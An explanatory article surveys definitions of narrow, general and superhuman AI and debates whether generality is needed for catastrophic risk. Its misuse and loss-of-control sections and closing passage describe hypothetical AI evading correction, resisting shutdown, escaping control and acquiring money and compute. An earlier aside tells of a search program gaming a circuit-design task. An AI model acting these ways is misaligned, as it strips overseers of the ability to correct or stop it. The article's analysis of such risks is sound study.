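# Narrow and general AI: whether a system must reason like a human to be dangerous

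## What narrow, general and superhuman mean

A chess engine can only play chess, while the model behind a chatbot can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a poem, with varying success. Researchers call an artificial intelligence (AI) system narrow, or specialised, if it performs well only within one field or a small set of tasks. They call it general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, or if people can adapt it to do so. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though researchers define it in competing ways.

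These terms matter in the dispute over whether an AI system must be general, or reason as people do, to pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a whole society, such as mass death or a lasting loss of people's ability to govern their own affairs. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, the chance of human extinction or a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Writers and lawmakers set different thresholds for "catastrophic", but almost any definition would include a pandemic from an engineered pathogen and exclude harm to one patient from a chatbot's bad advice.

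### Breadth and depth

Discussions of "general" AI often conflate breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, with depth, which is how well it does each of them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts the two on separate axes of a grid. The narrow column holds systems with a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A robot body would make a system more general, but a system can be in the general column without one.

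The rows measure depth by comparing a system with people. From level 2 upwards, those people are adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is judged only against that of people literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Depth required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
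| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none; a system here would be a superintelligence |

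(Older accounts of the grid call level 4 "Virtuoso".)

To be rated at a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the language models of September 2023 "Emerging AGI", the lowest AI level in the general column. They judged the models Competent at a few things, such as short essays and simple code, and Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They did not mean that ChatGPT was already AGI in the usual sense, though the rating is easy to misquote that way. In their view "Competent AGI" fits most existing definitions best, and no public system had reached it.

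Superhuman performance requires much less than superintelligence. It means doing a task better than the best human, whatever else the system can or cannot do. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all fields of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo from superintelligence because each is superhuman in a single domain.

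The grid is less precise than its percentiles make it look. It has only two values for breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid for this and proposed five levels of generality instead. A system's depth rating also depends on the test used. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but kept it out of the next level because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, points out that the same strengths and errors could put such a system at level 4 or level 1, depending on the benchmark. Morris and colleagues call their ratings approximate, and they leave open which tasks should count towards generality and what share of them a system must master.

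### A chess engine, a protein model and an agent

The chess engine Stockfish is in the superhuman row of the narrow column because it outplays every human at chess and can do nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one level lower.

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues group it with Stockfish because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote, nevertheless lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt a model trained on protein structure to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. Both classifications are defensible, since a model confined to molecular biology is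 narrow compared with the whole of human cognition but not compared with a tool that has one function. The choice matters because biological models are a standard example of a specialised system that might be dangerous, and it could determine whether a rule written for "general-purpose AI" covers them.

A current general-purpose model working as an agent is harder to place on the grid. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it run programs, use tools and act over many steps. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier systems have recently proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks. In the Linux kernel, it has found and validated nearly a thousand flaws that could each give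 a user unauthorized privileges on a machine, and drafted patches for them. Yet Genewein and colleagues also judge that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not general enough to count as Competent AGI. The grid's rule therefore places the agent at "Emerging AGI", the level of an unskilled human or somewhat better. That label may be correct, but it is almost useless for judging what the agent could do to a computer network.

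One overall rating cannot describe a jagged profile, in which a system's abilities are far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as expert at many challenging tasks but unable to do others that most people find simple. The 2023 paper had already recommended that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model. It also warned that the order in which skills arrive could matter for safety, since a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

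Whether a system counts as narrow, general or superhuman also depends on whether its tools count as part of it. A language model that plays mediocre chess becomes a superhuman player once it can consult Stockfish. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For assessing risk, their approach seems right, since any harm would come from the combined system. Narrow tools can also give a general-purpose system depth that its own training did not.

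### What "reason like a human" can mean

The claim that AI must reason like a human to be dangerous can mean at least three things. It can mean that the AI must use the same inner process as a human, handle the same range of tasks, or reach the same results.

A system shares the human process if it reaches its answers by steps like those in a human mind. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that present AI lacks some of these steps. In its chess endgame example, a model repeatedly proposed invalid positions without changing its approach, although it could write excellent code and had already loaded a chess library that would have checked them. The paper attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own performance and correct course. Because AI lacks such processes, people badly misjudge how its performance on one task will carry over to another.

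A system's range is the set of cognitive abilities it covers. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, social cognition, and planning and other executive functions. They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that lags behind people on any of the ten has not matched the generality of human intelligence. They score what a system accomplishes and ignore how, so their measure of range does not depend on the process the system uses. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools. People also fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

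A system only has to do a given task as well as a person does to get the same results. Stockfish plays chess better than humans do, without anything like their range of abilities. For this reason, Morris and colleagues base their grid on performance. They hold that even an AGI need not think or understand like a human, or be conscious.

Much of the dispute about dangerous AI comes from switching between these readings. Salim's article, for example, cites experiments by Apple researchers in which language models had trouble with mathematical problems, a finding about results. It then describes the models' outputs as closer to pattern-matching than to true reasoning, a claim about process, and concludes that superintelligence is less imminent than many had suggested, a claim about both range and level. Each step may be reasonable, but none follows from the one before without further argument.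 AI systems have since produced mathematical proofs, which overturn the finding about results but leave the question about process mostly unchanged.

People also infer in the opposite direction, assuming that a system that does well on one task is competent at similar ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with 758 consultants who used a language model at work. Using the model greatly improved their work on tasks within its abilities, but made their work worse on another task that was about as hard but beyond the model. A likely explanation is that they trusted the model on the second kind of task because it had helped them with the first.

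### Agency

None of these terms settles whether a system acts by itself. Agency means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives with little human direction. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide it into four dimensions: autonomy (freedom from outside direction), efficacy (the power to change the surroundings), the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and generality. Each comes in degrees. Since generality is only one of the four, a narrow system can still be an agent, and they count the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an agent. Their account does not require human-like mental states. A robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without human-like beliefs about the room.

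Their scale for efficacy, from 0 to 5, combines what a system can do with where it can do it. An agent scores 3 if it has only minor effects on the physical world, or if it has substantial effects that must pass through human intermediaries. The same model can therefore have very different profiles, depending on the tools and permissions that people give it. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that greater capability makes it feasible to let a system act alone, but that designers and users still choose whether to do so. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable in its domain but only returns a predicted structure.

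### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI can contribute to a catastrophe by several routes, and they make different demands on the system.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The user supplies the intention and usually much of the plan, so the system needs only some ability that the user lacks or could not otherwise apply at the same scale. It does not need goals of its own or skills outside the dangerous task.

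An accident is harm that nobody intends. It can happen when a system fails at its job or when people use it where errors do serious damage, and the cause may be that the system is too weak rather than too capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fabricated information and flawed computer code as typical failures. Errors by AI agents are more dangerous because an agent may act before anyone can step in. Whether such errors lead to disaster depends mainly on how heavily people rely on the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind strategy paper, expects severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or from misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Because mistakes involve no adversary, ordinary testing and safety engineering can do much to prevent them.

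Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. It usually requires the system to have agency and enough ability to evade or withstand attempts to stop it. Whether that ability amounts to general intelligence is contested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the risk as arising from within the system and argues for analysing it separately from misuse. It found most of the components of loss of control that it examined weakly plausible, but still recommended that governments keep monitoring them as models become more autonomous.

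These categories overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside everyday errors, but a system that had escaped control might itself build weapons or attack computer networks. Morris and colleagues also recognise structural risks, such as mass job displacement or a disruption of the balance of power between states, which can arise without misuse or malfunction. Reducing one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system also obeys people who mean harm.

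### The question and the main answers

People disagree about which property of an AI system, if any, makes it a catastrophic risk. Some say it is generality, usually combined with agency. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, for example, see catastrophic danger in future agents that are generally intelligent and misaligned. Others say superhuman performance in a single dangerous field can be enough. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* takes this position on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but grants that loss of control does depend on AGI. A third group holds that no threshold of capability determines whether a system is a catastrophic risk, because its effects depend on who has access to it, what it is connected to and how institutions respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology" is one example. Genewein and colleagues describe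 this possibility as one where even AGI might change society no more than the internet did, and slowly enough for people to adapt.

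## Competing definitions of general intelligence

Whether generality makes AI dangerous depends on what generality means. Morris and colleagues use a grid to rate what a system can do today. Other researchers measure how well a system would do in every possible environment, how efficiently it learns, how closely its abilities match those of an educated adult, or how much paid work it could take over. The same system can count as generally intelligent under one definition but not another, and some researchers think general intelligence does not exist.

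### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence for any machine, without using people as the standard. Informally, they take it to be an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. Guessing "one" every time is best if the coins are fair. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

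To get an agent's universal intelligence, one takes the reward it can expect in each environment, multiplies it by a weight for that environment, and adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far. Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is its universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is an environment, meaning the rule that produces the next observation and reward.
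- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could specify and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every extra bit.

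Suppose that the shortest description of one environment takes 10 bits and that of another takes 20. The simpler one has a weight of 1/1,024 and the other about one in a million, so success in the simpler environment counts about a thousand times as much. Legg and Hutter capped total reward so that they could compare an agent that does fairly well immediately with one that explores for a long time and then does better. With the cap, each environment determines how much reward is available early and how much late.

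Legg and Hutter chose the weights because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. The objection is serious because different weights could rank the same agents differently. The choice of reference computer raises a similar problem. Changing it alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even ten bits would change a weight about a thousandfold.

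Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is far from straightforward. Researchers can still compare some agents by reasoning about them. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and since no reward total can exceed 1, even perfect play adds no more than that weight to the sum. Deep Blue gets very little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

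That ranking makes sense as a measure of generality but is useless as a guide to danger, because a machine that designed lethal pathogens perfectly and did nothing else would also score close to zero. The formula places no limits on how an agent works internally, so a system could score very highly without reasoning like a person.

### Efficiency of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by achievement, whether in one game or in many. A developer can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying enormous amounts of practice, and neither makes the system better at anything new. OpenAI trained Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years of play. Five beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that reliably defeated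 it. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. Chollet argues that, with unlimited practice data, even a lookup table that returns the response stored for the most similar past situation could master any video game.

He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into skill at unfamiliar tasks. For each task, the calculation is roughly:

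value of the task × skill reached × expected value of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

A system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen scope of tasks. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the shortest good solution that the system must still work out, given its starting state and the simplest program that performed perfectly in training. It is zero if behaviour that worked in training also works in the test. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had from the start. Experience is the relevant, new information it took in during training, measured on the same scale. The expected value covers all the courses of training the system might go through, and a course that never produces enough skill adds nothing.

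Two learners reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6 (the numbers are invented). Each learner's intelligence on the task is the difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. The second starts with priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 0.9, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent on this task, even though both perform equally well.

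In Chollet's account, a finished game-playing program has skill but no intelligence. He attributes the intelligence to the process that produced the program, and compares a program that an engineer wrote to solve a particular test to the ink and paper of a written proof. The distinction is useful, but it separates intelligence from danger even more sharply than Legg and Hutter's formula does, because a program with a dangerous skill is dangerous however inefficient its training was. Efficient learning still matters to risk, since a system that picks up new skills quickly may acquire some that its developers never tested for.

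Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest known rules at finding the longest. They cope well with puzzles in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. He therefore treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within some scope of tasks, and proposes using the human scope because it is the only one researchers can currently assess.

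Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be calculated exactly because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. As a practical substitute, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only the sort of knowledge that infants seem to have about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

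### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses the human standard, but applies it to abilities rather than to learning. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

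| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add to a short list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
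| Long-term memory storage | recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | react to a signal; copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model, so its profile is better evidence about the method than about current AI. The model received full marks in mathematics but could not store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since the model had to relearn the context in every interaction.

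Developers work around models' memory problems by feeding them very long inputs or connecting them to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues want to test a system together with its tools, so they would count what the workarounds let it do. If an agent can use a file of notes to resume a cyberattack the next morning, it is hardly less dangerous because the model itself retains nothing from the day before. The warning still applies to tasks that take weeks, for which Hendrycks and colleagues expect long inputs to become too expensive and unreliable.

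The total score in "A Definition of AGI" depends heavily on weighting its ten abilities equally, which the paper presents as only one reasonable choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57% on the same results. The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery of every ability on the list, and many people with university degrees would presumably fall short on at least one.

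Hendrycks and colleagues define several strategically important kinds of AI besides AGI, including one that could create a pandemic pathogen. They say that some of these could arrive before AGI, and they do not treat AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

### An average or a measure of balance

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. For example, GPT-5's perfect mathematics score offsets its lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and still be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

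The geometric mean of the same ten scores is the tenth root of their product. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean is also zero. If that score rose to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%.

Both results seem wrong as a verdict on GPT-5, which was neither more than halfway to human generality in every useful sense nor devoid of general ability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

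average at p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores pull the result down harder. It becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, at p = −1. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the single lowest score. Fourati calculates the average for every value of p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of all these results as the system's coherence. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

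The case for coherence is that abilities depend on one another. A person with very poor working memory will struggle to reason well, and a machine with one broken part may not run at all. Fourati also applied the method to the results of four other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 17 benchmarks. He found that models with similar average scores could differ sharply in coherence.

His numbers are less reliable than they look. The geometric mean of 16% he reports for GPT-5 depends on replacing a zero, which would have made the mean zero, with a tiny positive number. A replacement a hundred times smaller would cut the mean to about 10%. He also finds it encouraging that GPT-5's coherence is close to its score of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, but two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

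Coherence is reasonable to measure when judging whether a machine could replace a person in all kinds of work. It may also matter for loss of control, since a system with no lasting memory would be less able to carry out a plan over months. It is less relevant to misuse, because the user can supply whatever the system lacks.

### Paid work, and one claim under several definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, the evidence has to come from the work employers can hand over to machines, so no test of memory or reasoning is decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered an even simpler criterion, $100 billion in profit, but object that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

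The choice of definition can determine whether current systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or efficiency of learning. Under economic definitions the result was unclear, because he had no evidence on how far AI had replaced labour. The claim could not be assessed under a sixth position, which treats the term "AGI" as empty.

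Aguilera Briones did all the selecting and scoring himself. Newer systems might change some of the results, but they are less likely to change his explanation for the disagreement, which is that the definitions measure different quantities. Better evidence about machines will therefore not by itself make the definitions agree. He adds that whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect share prices, regulation and contracts.

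### Whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the concept of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument, made as he was leaving Meta, that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory.

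Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He considers a brain general because its architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks roughly the same is true of large AI models. He also drew the opposite lesson from the chess example, writing that it is remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

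LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant. They argue that people, with their limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and do not notice the rest.

LeCun's side has the stronger argument on this point. Even a very slow learner could master anything computable given unlimited time, so Hassabis's standard does not distinguish a brilliant mind from a dull one. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related point in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He wrote that a universal computer can imitate any other computer, but usually much more slowly, and that the slowdown might make it much less intelligent.

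The broader case against generality is weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. This rules out a method that is best at everything. But as Chollet notes, the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, while the problems that arise in our universe are a special subset. One system can be much better than another across that subset, which is all most people mean by "general". Legg and Hutter's formula can also rank systems even if none can reach the top of its scale, so the impossibility of excelling at everything does not undermine it in the way Goldfeder and colleagues suggest.

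Goldfeder and colleagues recommend replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning an AI that can learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They expect specialists to outperform generalists because a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates them, and they doubt that a machine for folding both proteins and laundry would match a protein specialist. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so their definition keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in "AGI".

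Their argument gives no reason to worry less about AI. A system that met their definition could learn to outdo people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and refusing to call it general would not make it less dangerous. LeCun himself is not alarmed, for the separate reason that he thinks being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, while LeCun's side was arguing that AGI is a confused goal, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that developers had already reached it. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, the researchers first drop four requirements that no one applies to people: that a generally intelligent system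 be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass human ability.

They then sort the evidence into three tiers, as one might when judging a person. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that leading language models have met the lower two. In a 2025 Turing test that supports this view, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. AI has since produced mathematical results of the kind the top tier seems to require, such as the work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

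Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", but they think people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic.

Critics object that language models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength is as good as one who took a single year. Chollet would say this reply misses what intelligence is, because the two masters are equally skilled but the one who needed a year is more intelligent. Neither side has made a factual mistake. They define intelligence differently, and no benchmark could settle which definition is right.

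In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies *Nature* later printed, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and language models alike by their behaviour. He argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, so there is no rival to intelligence as an explanation. But engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and in his view this mechanism explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence.

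Vannacci's argument proves less than he claims, because knowing what engineers trained a model to do does not explain how it solved a particular problem, and he accepts that the steps are hard to retrace. His reasoning also seems to imply, oddly, that people would lose their claim to intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour in full, unless one simply defines intelligence by the human case.

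*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), another reply in the same journal, argues instead that good results on individual tasks do not establish general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues succeed only by changing what AGI has historically meant. The second charge is hard to assess because the field has never agreed on one meaning. A well-known argument, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin restated at Daily Nous, supports the first. A large enough look-up table could in principle give the right typed response to every typed input, and no one would call it intelligent. The example shows that correct output alone cannot prove intelligence. It also shows why the dispute matters less for safety, since a table containing working instructions for a weapon would be as harmful as a thinking adviser who gave the same ones.

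Two industry leaders made the claim with much less argument in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Both lead companies that profit from confidence in AI. That does not make their claim false, but no one can check it without a definition.

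AGI Society therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. The results were strong but uneven: Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on one of automation. It came close to a perfect score in one set-up of ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, though the organisation behind the test warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Nobody had yet tried the model on some of the proposed tests. AGI Society also cautions against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes result. One model does not necessarily have all the abilities of its company's systems, and OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify it.

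### Whether a vague term weakens arguments about risk

Disagreement over what AGI means weakens some warnings about it. A forecast that AGI will bring catastrophe within ten years can't be checked unless the forecaster says which definition applies. On Chen and colleagues' definition AGI is already here, while on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition GPT-5 was little more than halfway there. Laws and contracts that take effect when AGI arrives have the same problem, with more serious consequences. Aguilera Briones limits the problem to cases like these, in which something depends on the label itself. Researchers can study how a system behaves and what risks it poses without deciding whether to call it AGI.

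People can notice that AI is becoming broader and more capable, and prepare for what that might bring, without agreeing on exactly what general intelligence is. The Bay Area also has no sharp boundary, and people argue about which towns belong to it. Someone driving there from Chicago can ignore the argument, because the road is the same for most of the way, and can still truthfully say they are getting closer.

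AI has reached the stage at which some definitions count it as generally intelligent and others do not. An argument about risk is therefore more useful if it replaces the term "general intelligence" with the specific abilities the argument depends on. Someone who fears that AI could escape human control, for example, can ask whether a system is able to plan over months, obtain money and computing power, and resist being shut down. Evaluators can look for each of these abilities. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage was relevant to whether it could plan over months, but its full marks in mathematics were of little help in judging any of the three.

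Listing the abilities that AGI requires also keeps the term from changing meaning partway through an argument. AGI as Chen and colleagues define it arrived without a catastrophe, but this does not refute a warning about systems that match or surpass people in every faculty. A score of 57% toward AGI is also no evidence that a system is safe, because the abilities it lacks may have nothing to do with the harm in question.

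## The case that generality is what makes AI dangerous

Many of the best-known warnings about AI concern machines that could do most of what people can do. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) separated the ethical issues of the near future from the problem of keeping AI safe as its intelligence approaches that of humans. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) distinguished narrow AI from general AI.

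One of Krakovna's examples of AI going wrong involves a narrow system. Researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a configurable circuit board. The program instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. Krakovna expects surprises from a general system to be far worse, because it would be more powerful and harder to understand. She thinks general AI would pose an existential risk even if an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors, were impossible.

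Her comparison doesn't explain why breadth should matter, rather than power of any kind. The argument that it does rests on how humans came to dominate other species, the resistance that any attempt to take power would meet, and the tendency of abilities to improve together.

### How humans came to dominate other species

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people do. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's position to its brains, which made complex societies possible and let people accumulate technical, economic and scientific advances. He developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same title. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, *Superintelligence* (2014), humanity's fate would come to depend on a superintelligent machine just as the gorillas' fate now depends on humans.

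No single skill seems to explain human dominance. People use language to pool what they have learned and technology to make up for what their bodies lack. Clothing and fire, for instance, let them settle in climates that would otherwise have killed them. A chess engine can beat every human, but its skill has no such effect outside chess. On this argument, a machine would threaten human dominance only if it surpassed people in the general abilities on which that dominance depends.

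The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) points out that brains grew far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than afterwards, yet no earlier species gained comparable control over the world. He accepts Bostrom's point, taken from Yudkowsky, that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and a human to be more like the one between a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants do not rule mice.

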